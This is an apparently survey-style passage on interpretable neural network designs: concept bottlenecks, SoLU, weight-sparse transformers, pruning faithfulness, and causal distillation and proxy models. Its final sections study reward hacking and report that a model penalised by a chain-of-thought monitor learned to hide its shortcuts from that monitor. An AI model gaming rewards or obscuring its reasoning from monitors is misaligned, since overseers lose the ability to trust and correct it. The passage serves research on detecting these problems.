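*Chat-CBM* (2025) combines a concept bottleneck for images with a frozen language model. When the images have concept labels, it trains the concept predictor and the label predictor independently to limit leakage, and converts each concept that scores above 0.5 into words. If the language model receives only these words, it does not receive the decimals that revealed whether a digit was odd or even, and a person can make a correction by editing text.

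The second half of such a system is harder to interpret than a linear f. Debot and Marra distinguish between a model whose answer depends only on interpretable information and one whose steps from that information to the answer are themselves interpretable. A language model that names a bird from a list of its features could meet the first standard but not the second. For images without concept labels, Chat-CBM uses a model called CLIP to score each concept by comparing the image with a description of it. Parisini and colleagues warn that such similarity scores may leak information in much the same way as scores from sequentially trained models, so it again matters whether the system passes on the scores or only the words.

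The incompleteness problem is extreme for a concept layer inside a generative language model. Birds have a few hundred useful attributes, but no list of named concepts determines the next word of an arbitrary sentence. Such a model would almost certainly need a side channel, which would probably carry most of the grammar and factual detail.

It would then be hard to report the channel's share meaningfully. If 95 of every 100 words stay the same when someone switches the channel off, the independence score is 95%, but the five words that change could include the dose in a medical answer. For text, it would be more useful to measure the share separately for each kind of output that people intend to check or correct.

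## Sparse networks: SoLU and weight-sparse transformers

IIT and concept bottlenecks require people to name the variables before training, so any readable variables in the network are there partly because someone asked for them. Another approach specifies no variables and only encourages sparsity, for example by letting few neurons be strongly active at once or few weights differ from zero. A neuron in such a network might track whether a string began with a single or a double quote, even though nobody included that variable in the training objective. The network may still compute other things where the pressure towards sparsity is weak, and the AI company Anthropic found signs of this when it tried the approach in 2022.

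### An activation function that favours single neurons

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. It spreads each feature over many neurons, and the overlaps cause little trouble because few features are present at once.

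Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage superposition by changing the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers. The usual function multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that neuron alone. The replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax converts the layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest inputs get most of the total. SoLU multiplies each input by its share, so four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) give about (2, 0, 2, 0). The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) stay almost the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. SoLU therefore weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature with its own neuron.

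SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues found that an extra layer normalisation after SoLU removed this loss in performance. With the extra normalisation, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters did as well as ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model it was. They spent a minute or two on the texts that activated each neuron most, and marked the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons was about 35% without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored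 about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so the normalisation may account for part of the gain.

### How layer normalisation restores a suppressed feature

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. (A learned scale and shift follow, but they don't matter here.) Multiplying every activation by the same positive number changes nothing in the result, so the normalisation undoes any shrinking that affects the whole layer equally. The division inside softmax is shrinking of this kind, and it cancels:

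LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x))

For example, suppose a layer has four neurons, where feature A adds 4 to the first neuron's input and feature B adds (1, 1, −1, −1) to the inputs of all four.

| Features present | Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| B | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| A and B | 5, 1, −1, −1 | 4.89, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58 |

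Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activations right after SoLU, where B is weak. But the next layer receives B at full strength when A is absent, and almost none of it when both are present. This fits their hypothesis that SoLU models have two tiers of features: some that align with neurons and are easy to see, and others that have a large effect only when none of the first kind is active.

As a test, the researchers collected texts that activated neurons weakly as well as strongly. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples according to whether each fitted that description. Among weak activations, examples that did not fit were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the difference was striking.

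Elhage and colleagues concluded that the hidden features are probably essential to the model's performance and arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe that they understood everything. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more features, including in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. Performance recovered once the network could spread features again, which they took as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

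They later cautioned that the strongest activations show little about what a neuron does when it is weakly active, particularly if the design encourages strong activations to look clean. Hidden features would be in the weak activations, so the rise from 35% to 60% is almost no evidence of how complete the readable part is. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the passage of hidden features through layer normalisation as SoLU's main limitation, which resembles leakage in concept bottlenecks.

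Setting activations to exactly zero would prevent this, because later normalisation cannot enlarge a zero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model, trained on children's stories, that keeps at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active. A language model described what activated each of 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to predict whether new texts would activate them. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The ordinary model reached that loss with an eighth as many MLP neurons.

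### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) put the main constraint on the weights instead. A neuron with few non-zero weights can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading a concept widely. The OpenAI researchers trained their models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. They let all weights be non-zero at first, then lowered the permitted number over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models. Activations are also mildly sparse, with about a quarter non-zero at each restricted location.

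To measure how readable the result was, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task:

1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads, writes or attends.
2. Freeze each switched-off node at its average activation over the training data.
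3. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to lower both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. Keep the smallest set that reaches a chosen error, and count the edges, meaning the non-zero weights between its nodes.

For any given error, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with comparable pretraining loss. A dense model is an ordinary one, with nearly all its weights non-zero. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

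In a network of fixed total size, reducing the number of non-zero weights made circuits smaller but worsened general performance. Widening the network while holding the number of non-zero weights constant improved both. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Their models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as equally capable dense models.

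Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on block multiplications but about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that networks with irregular zeros will never be as efficient as dense ones. The loss of efficiency is far greater than the small, fixed loss in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which used different constraints.

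A short note from the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to pretrain a new model as a downside that the researchers accept because it makes the circuits so clean. People are therefore unlikely to deploy these models, and their value depends mostly on what researchers can learn from them about dense models.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

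In one task, the model must close a string in code with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. The published circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

First, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer respond to the opening quote. The quote detector is positive for both single and double quotes, while the quote type classifier is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

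Then an attention head in a later layer carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies more of the value from positions where the two match well. Here the query is a positive constant and the key comes from the quote detector, so the head attends to the opening quote. The value comes from the quote type classifier, so the head outputs a positive number if the opening quote is double and a negative one if it is single. The sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

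Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the nodes by swapping activations by hand. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data but others do not, so the descriptions cover only what the nodes do in this task.

A second circuit provided more convincing evidence because it predicted the model's mistakes. The model must decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the list correctly counts as nested. Among 40 tokens they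 give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

The whole sparse model, without pruning, made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar capability. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list also made the sparse model predict two closing brackets, as the circuit implies. Nobody had chosen averaging as the algorithm in advance, so this is better evidence of discovery than a high IIA after IIT.

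These cases are favourable because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. For more complex tasks, a concept was often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models.

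### Circuits that the pruning may have created

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks. On a third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models did. The circuits also looked readable, but several tests suggested that the pruning had partly created them.

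In one test, Drori pruned a sparse model to do a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes was over 95% accurate, while the ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. There was no reason for the model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, so choosing which nodes to remove had apparently been enough to create one.

Nodes could also change roles after pruning. One node classified sentences as questions in the pruned model but not in the intact one. In a pruned pronoun circuit, an attention head attended equally to every word, although it attended strongly to the name in the intact model.

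The clearest mismatch between the pruned circuits and the intact model appeared on new inputs. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only prompts whose two names had opposite genders, so choosing the opposite gender to the second name worked equally well. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target error. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the intact model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong because they used the second-name rule, which the intact model cannot have been relying on.

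Layer normalisation also contributes here. Pruning removes most of the nodes that write to the final layer, so the activations there shrink, and the last normalisation scales up whatever is left. If 100 nodes each push slightly towards the right answer, five of them can look sufficient after this scaling. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the intact model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one sparse model but worse in a smaller one, so the scaling was not the only problem.

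Drori concludes that the flaw is in the pruning method, not in sparse training. Drori also replaced removed nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, but concedes that the averages used by Gao and colleagues might have given more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits do not meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, under which giving an irrelevant node any value it takes on other inputs should make no difference. This criticism does not undermine the bracket predictions, since they came true in the unpruned model. The 16-fold figure is less certain, because it compares how few nodes and edges can be made to do a task in each model, and nobody has shown that the ratio would hold with a more faithful pruning method.

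One reply to Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, so that a circuit cannot depend on removing exactly the right ones. The random swaps in the later InterpBench networks address a similar problem, but an adversary would search for the worst combination.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual MLP weights without using circuits or tasks. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On text not used to write the rules, the rules for 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from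 a model by Gao and colleagues reliably passed. In a pair of models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

This result, obtained without pruning for a task, confirms that sparsity makes individual parts more readable. But at least 85% of the non-zero weights sampled had no short description that passed. Some of those weights hardly affect the output, but even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter had a description that passed.

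### Bridges to a dense model

To learn about an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back. Both are linear, except that the encoder keeps only the largest values.

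The training adds three terms to the usual language-modelling loss. The first penalises differences between the converted activations and the other model's actual activations. The second starts a run in the dense model, converts the activations at one point and finishes in the sparse model, penalising any change from the dense model's normal output. The third does the same in the opposite direction.

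An edit then passes from the sparse model to the dense one as follows, using the quote task:

1. Choose a channel in the sparse circuit, here one that acts as the quote type classifier at the input to the final attention layer.
2. Run the sparse model on a double-quoted string and a single-quoted one, and subtract the channel's first activation from its second at each token.
3. Multiply each difference by the bridge's vector for that channel, after correcting for the two models' different scales.
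4. Add the result to the dense model's activations on the double-quoted string, at a strength between 0 and 1.

For instance, if the channel goes from 2 to −2, a full-strength edit adds −4 times the bridge's vector. In the experiment, the edit steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. In a second task, the dense model should output a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". Editing a channel that distinguishes such lines made a colon more likely after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

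These results show that the directions found with the bridge influence the dense model's answers as expected. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and say only that they are consistent with editing the dense model's own representation. The results don't show that the dense model has a quote detector, or that a single head carries the quote type to the end of the string. The edit enters the dense model as a vector, and the later layers then produce the answer by a mechanism the results don't identify.

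The bridge may also have learned directions that the dense model responds to but doesn't normally use, as DAS can, because its training rewards decoders whose output makes the dense model behave correctly. The penalty on differences between activations counters this by keeping converted activations close to natural ones. But that penalty applies to complete activation patterns from real inputs, while an edit changes one channel and may produce a combination that never occurs.

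The two models could also compute differently between bridges. Gao and colleagues trained only on runs that cross from one model to the other once, though ideally they would have trained on every possible mixture of sparse and dense layers. Mean-difference patching between single- and double-quoted strings in the dense model alone would help show what the bridge adds. If that works just as well, successful steering through the bridge gives little reason to believe that the sparse circuit describes the dense model. Drori also trained bridges but did not use them in any of the tests.

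Both kinds of model also made errors on the long lists, which is separate evidence of similarity because a bridge could not have created this match. Still, many ways of counting brackets would fail on long lists. Korznikov and colleagues give a reason to expect differences in the details. They trained a dense layer to imitate an MLP layer from their sparse transformer, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. Although the two layers did nearly the same job, knowing what the sparse neurons do would not be enough to explain a particular dense neuron.

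### Finding sparse structure without a new model

Some researchers try to make an already trained model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports doing this to attention patterns while keeping the original pretraining loss. But sparsity does not guarantee simple computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned the weights of trained vision transformers and found that the weights became more modular, while the circuits for recognising particular classes became slightly larger. Those networks kept 10% to 30% of their weights, many times the share in the sparsest models trained by Gao and colleagues, so the result may not apply to stronger sparsity imposed throughout training.

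Others leave the dense model's computation almost unchanged and look for sparse units within it. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from a few places and writes to a few others. On models with up to 27 billion parameters, this method gave circuits with fewer edges than those from trained replacement layers of equal accuracy, and needed less than 1% of the data. It also avoids much of what Yan and colleagues call the fidelity gap between a trained replacement and the original. However, the researcher still partly chooses the units, because one matrix has many factorisations and requiring A and B to be mostly zeros selects among them.

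Ordinary neurons may be adequate for some purposes. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Where that holds, researchers can trace a circuit in the deployed model itself and do not have to ask whether it transfers from another model. The models of Gao and colleagues would still have the advantage that the connections between their units are few enough for a person to follow one by one.

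## Models trained to stand in for a deployed model

When a company can't or won't retrain a model that people already use, researchers can train a second model to imitate it and study the imitation, as with the bridges between sparse and dense models. They can make the imitation closer by training the second model to match how the deployed one responds to changes, as well as its answers on ordinary inputs. How much this reveals about the deployed model depends on whether researchers change its internal states or only its inputs.

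### Swapping activations in teacher and student

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) added interchange interventions to this training. The teacher was a 12-layer BERT, which predicts hidden words in a text, and the students had six or three layers.

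In one of their examples, the base is "I ate some ___" and the source is "The water ___ solid". The researchers copy the activations above one word from the source run into the base run, in matching layers of both networks. If the teacher then predicts "pizza" and the student predicts "salad", training moves the student towards "pizza". The loss is

L = Σ Loss( T(b, Π(P) ← s), S(b, P ← s) )

where T is the teacher, S the student, P a part of the student and Π(P) the matching part of the teacher. This is the IIT loss with the teacher in the place of the program. But the teacher is frozen, and the student is the simpler model that has to fit it. High agreement on new pairs of sentences would therefore be evidence about the teacher, which ordinary IIT cannot provide about an untouched network.

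Each training step swaps 30% of the word positions in one randomly chosen layer. The researchers kept the three losses of ordinary distillation, which reward correct predictions and a match with the original model's output probabilities and last-layer activations. The table gives averages over 15 runs. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the hidden words, GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD tests question answering.

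| Student | Perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE score | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ordinary distillation | 29.51 | 67.42 | 68.38 |
| 3 layers, with swaps | 24.85 | 69.36 | 70.50 |
| 6 layers, ordinary distillation | 15.69 | 75.80 | 79.99 |
| 6 layers, with swaps | 13.59 | 76.67 | 81.33 |

When the researchers also matched last-layer activations after swaps, the six-layer student improved slightly further, to a perplexity of 13.45 and a GLUE score of 77.14.

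These consistent gains suggest that swaps carry useful information about the teacher, but they measure the student's task performance. The main results do not report how often student and teacher agree after a swap on sentences outside the training data, which matters most here. A six-layer BERT is also hardly easier to understand than a 12-layer one, so someone would still have to interpret the student.

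### Causal Proxy Models

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) trains a proxy model with named parts to predict how the original model's rating of a restaurant review would change if, say, the review criticised the service instead of praising it. Anyone who has the edited review can run the original model on it, but usually nobody has written one, so the proxy learns to predict the change without it.

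Let N be the model to be explained, P the proxy, x a review and x′ an edited version in which one concept has changed. Both variants of the proxy learn to match N on ordinary reviews, and each has its own loss for edited reviews:

- **The input-based variant** receives the original review plus a learned token that means, for example, "service becomes negative". Its loss is Loss( N(x′), P(x + token) ).
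- **The hidden-state variant** receives the original review, and the researchers overwrite its activations for service with those from any other review that criticises the service. Its loss is Loss( N(x′), P(x, H ← s) ), where H is the block of activations for service and s is the other review. This variant also has a third loss, which trains a small classifier to read each concept's label from its block.

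The swap happens only inside the proxy. The model being explained receives only whole reviews as input, so none of these losses depends on how it represents service.

For BERT, the researchers assigned each of four concepts (food, service, noise and ambiance) its own block of 192 numbers in the first token's 768-number vector at layer 10. The last two layers can still use the other tokens' vectors, so information about service could bypass the service block.

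They used the CEBaB benchmark, which starts from 2,299 real reviews. Crowdworkers edited these to change one concept at a time, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. The true effect of an edit is N(x′) − N(x), the change in the model's scores for one to five stars. The table shows the average distance between the true and predicted effects on test reviews, for proxies trained on human edits.

| Model explained | Best earlier method | GPT-3 writes the edit | Input-based proxy | Hidden-state proxy |
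|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The earlier methods had not used edited reviews, which explains at most part of the gap. When the researchers gave the edits to one of the best of these methods, its error for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73.

The errors in the GPT-3 column are about the same as the proxies' errors, although that method needs no stand-in. GPT-3 rewrites the review, and the original model rates the result. The proxies did clearly better when human edits were unavailable and the researchers paired different real reviews that matched on every concept but one. For BERT, the two proxies then had errors of 0.63 and 0.60, compared with 0.71 for GPT-3.

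The benchmark therefore measures agreement about the effects of edits to four concepts in restaurant reviews. A further experiment gives some evidence about the models' internals. Each proxy starts as an exact copy of the model it explains, so the researchers could try the same swaps before training the proxy. For BERT, the error was 0.80, not much better than the 0.84 from using a random review in place of the edited one. Training reduced the error to 0.45. The original BERT may well represent service somewhere, but the proxy's service block doesn't show where, because the block acquired its role in training.

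### CAuSE

*CAuSE* produces sentences instead of predicted effects. It explains frozen classifiers that judge an image and a text together, for example whether a meme is offensive. The system works as follows:

1. The classifier's encoder turns the image and text into a vector c, and its final layers, the head, turn c into a label.
2. A small network converts c into the first input of GPT-2, which writes an explanation.
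3. Another network adds up GPT-2's scores for every possible word over the whole sentence and converts the total into a vector the size of c.
4. A second head, with the same design as the first, turns this vector into a label.

GPT-2 learns from explanations that people wrote or checked. Other losses train the second head to give the same labels as the first and to have similar weights. The interchange intervention training (IIT) loss comes from swapping a random 20% of the neurons in both heads.

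These swaps take place in the heads, while the explanation comes from GPT-2. To connect the two, the paper proves that the vector from step 3 must equal c, but only in an idealised case with two neurons and identical, fixed weights. Even then, the proof would apply to GPT-2's scores and not to its words. GPT-2 writes "storm" whether "storm" and "cloud" score 2.0 and 1.0 or 2.0 and 1.3, but step 3 receives different numbers in each case. The second head could therefore use information that never appears in the sentence, much as concept scores can leak information not described by their labels.

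The paper measures faithfulness with a score called CCMR. For each test input, the researchers find the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. They shift c until the classifier's head gives that label, then pass the shifted vector to the explainer and check whether the explainer gives that label too. CCMR is the F1 score for this agreement. Because GPT-2 often produces text that names no label, they take the harmonic mean of CCMR and the share of usable explanations.

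In 10 of 12 pairings of a classifier with a data set, CAuSE had a higher combined score (25% to 81%) than versions trained without the IIT and weight-matching losses. But for one meme classifier, these losses raised the combined score from 10.5% to 52.7% by raising the share of usable explanations from 5.7% to 50.1%, even though agreement among the usable ones fell from 67.9% to 55.4%. Some of the other differences are very small, and all the results come from a single random seed.

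A more basic limitation is that CCMR checks only the label, not the reason given for it. One classifier answered yes when asked whether a picture showed a storm, and CAuSE produced the explanation "yes because it is black and white". The paper takes this as a sign that the classifier relied on a shortcut. That could be true, but CCMR would score "yes because of the clouds" the same. Showing the classifier a colour version of the picture would be a much better test.

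In the one other evaluation, which did assess the reasons, a multimodal language model ranked explanations by how well they fitted the words and image regions that LIME, an attribution method, identified as important to the classifier. On a scale from 0 to 2, CAuSE averaged between 1.01 and 1.15 on the three data sets, and the version without the IIT and weight-matching losses averaged between 0.67 and 0.93. This is modest evidence that the reasons improved, but it covers only one classifier and depends on LIME's attributions being correct.

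### The same answers from different computations

A stand-in can match a model under every tested change and still compute its answers differently. Suppose a model rates two-sentence reviews by starting at 3 stars, adding 1 for each positive sentence and subtracting 1 for each negative one. It has one unit per sentence and does not record whether a sentence is about food or service. The stand-in also starts at 3, but adds a food score and a service score.

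| Review | Model: first sentence, second sentence | Proxy: food, service | Stars from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pasta was delicious. The waiter was kind. | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5 |
| The pasta was awful. The waiter was kind. | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 3 |
| The waiter was rude. The pasta was delicious. | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 3 |

The proxy and the model agree on every review with one sentence about each topic, and on every edit of such a review. Swapping the proxy's food score also works perfectly. With the first review as the base and the second as the source, the proxy gives 3 stars, as the model does when it reads the second review. But the model has no food variable. The last two reviews put its units in the same state, although the food is awful in one and delicious in the other, so no alignment map could recover the food score from those units.

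The difference matters for other kinds of review. The model gives "The pasta was awful. The dessert was awful." 1 star, but the proxy gives it 2 if its food score cannot go below −1. Testing more kinds of input would reveal this mismatch, but it would not distinguish two networks that add three digits in different orders, because their outputs agree on every possible input.

In practice, student models reorganise what they learn from their teachers. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers, continue number sequences such as 1, 2, 3, 4. They found attention heads with similar roles in both models and removed them one at a time. The table shows how much each removal reduced the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one.

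| Role of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moving them to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Finding the next number | −35% | −78% |

Someone who used DistilGPT2 as a stand-in would correctly conclude that GPT-2 has heads with these roles, but would greatly overestimate how much GPT-2 depends on each one. One MLP layer in DistilGPT2 also seemed to perform the functions of two in GPT-2, and another GPT-2 head had no counterpart in DistilGPT2.

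Haskins and Adams also devised a score for how similar two models are internally, and closer performance did not always mean a higher score. BERT and its student were closer in performance on this task than GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, but scored 0.89 for internal similarity, compared with 0.95. Such scores are hard to interpret on their own, since GPT-2 and BERT's student, which are not teacher and student, still scored 0.77.

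However, imitation probably makes two models more alike than their shared task requires. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that existing distillation methods can indirectly pass on properties such as how the teacher locates objects and which manipulated images fool it. But most of these properties concern how a network responds to inputs, and two networks could share them while organising their computation differently.

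### Matching internal states as well

The most direct remedy is to include the stand-in's internal states in the training target. Causal distillation does this by swapping internal states in both networks. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) instead compares activations in selected attention heads, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher and 1- and 3-billion-parameter models as students.

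The method starts from heads that matter for a task, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. It pairs each student head with the teacher head whose removal leaves performance at the most similar level. It then adds a loss that is lower when the paired heads have more similar activations, as measured by CKA. CKA compares which examples each head represents similarly, so it works even when the heads use different coordinates.

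On the box task, the 3-billion-parameter student reached 82% accuracy, compared with 77% after training the same heads on the teacher's answers alone. The teacher scored 85%. Pairing the heads at random reduced the student's accuracy to 63%.

The researchers then tested the smaller student on new prompts to see whether the mechanism had transferred.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and activations |
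|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of paired heads (CKA) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of the paired heads' causal effects | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA mostly shows that training reached its target. The other two rows are better evidence because the loss did not directly reward them. The second column also supports the argument about behaviour, since training on answers alone barely changed the internal measures. With a rank correlation of 0.55, however, the two models still differ considerably in which heads matter most, and similar activations can come from different earlier steps.

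This remedy requires access to the teacher's weights, which outside researchers often lack. Wadhwa and colleagues also needed a known circuit in the teacher. That requirement is reasonable for giving a small model a particular ability, which was their purpose, but it makes the method less useful for interpretability, because a researcher who already knows the teacher's circuit has less need for a stand-in to find it. Matching whole layers avoids pairing individual heads, but Wadhwa and colleagues still used the known circuit to choose the layers, and the similarity of the paired heads rose only to 0.45.

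Whatever the training method, researchers with access to both networks could make matching swaps on new inputs and report how often the outputs agree. They should include swaps in parts the alignment leaves out, and compare the result with that of a student that learned only from outputs.

### Using the stand-in in place of the original

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a Causal Proxy Model could replace the model it explains. Their proxies predicted star ratings about as well as the original models. For BERT, the hidden-state proxy trained on human edits had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the original. Its error in predicting the effects of edits was 0.38 for its own ratings and 0.45 for the original's.

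Replacing the deployed model with the proxy removes the problem of transfer and seems the best solution where it is possible. But the proxy starts from the original's weights, so replacement amounts to retraining the deployed model, which using a stand-in was supposed to avoid. Listing the relevant concepts is also much easier for restaurant reviews than for a general-purpose language model.

Replacement does not make the readable part complete either. An error of 0.38 is still substantial. When the researchers set the food block to "unknown" to remove food's influence on the ratings, the correlation between food and rating fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for other concepts also changed, so the blocks evidently do not separate the concepts cleanly.

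### Claiming only what the behaviour supports

Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs cannot train a stand-in to match its internals, or replace the model with the stand-in. They can still use a stand-in to support claims about the deployed model, such as "this model would give a lower rating if the review criticised the service". Anyone can check such a claim by editing the review and running the deployed model on it. The claim could help a restaurant owner contest a rating, and it can be true even if the model has no internal variable for service.

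The proxy can then be used to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Reviews rewritten by GPT-3 serve the same purpose, with the advantage that the deployed model itself produces the final answer. A proxy is probably more useful when there are too many cases to rewrite or when each query to the deployed model is expensive.

How reliable the predictions are depends on how varied the test inputs are. A proxy with a low error on edits to one topic could still be wrong about the review that calls both the pasta and the dessert awful. Users should therefore check a sample of the proxy's predictions against the deployed model, and most of the sample should come from kinds of input that the proxy did not see in training.

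## Using a model's readable parts as a training signal

A company that trains a stand-in leaves its deployed model unchanged. It could instead train the deployed model to improve a measurement of its internals, such as a probe's score on its activations. IIT also uses a readable part of a network to change its weights, but it rewards the network when that part controls the output in a chosen way, whereas a penalty on a probe's score rewards any change that improves the score.

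### Rewarding structure and rewarding a report

Suppose a company trains a model to write code that passes a set of tests. Sometimes the model takes a shortcut and passes the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. A monitor looks for shortcuts, and the company penalises the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Leaving false alarms aside,

P(alarm) = P(shortcut) × P(alarm | shortcut)

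where the last term is the share of shortcuts that the monitor detects. If the model takes shortcuts on 20% of tasks and the monitor detects 90% of them, there is an alarm on 18% of tasks. That figure halves if the model takes half as many shortcuts. It also halves if the model takes as many as before and the monitor detects only 45% of them. The penalty is the same either way, but a shortcut that passes the tests still earns the reward for the task, so the second outcome can pay better.

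IIT is less prone to this. A training signal based on a probe would reward the unit in the small adding network that held x + y but had no effect on the output, but IIT would not. IIT can still miss computation in the parts it does not reward, so the strictness loss checks them. Training on concept labels is closer to rewarding a report, since it rewards a unit only for matching its label, and leakage is one result.

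### The Gemini 4 training run

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), standard models cannot do long sequences of reasoning without this text, so monitoring it works best against harms that require complex reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second model to read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. This could detect reward hacking far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. But when they penalised a model for what such a monitor found, the model learned to hack without making this obvious in its reasoning.

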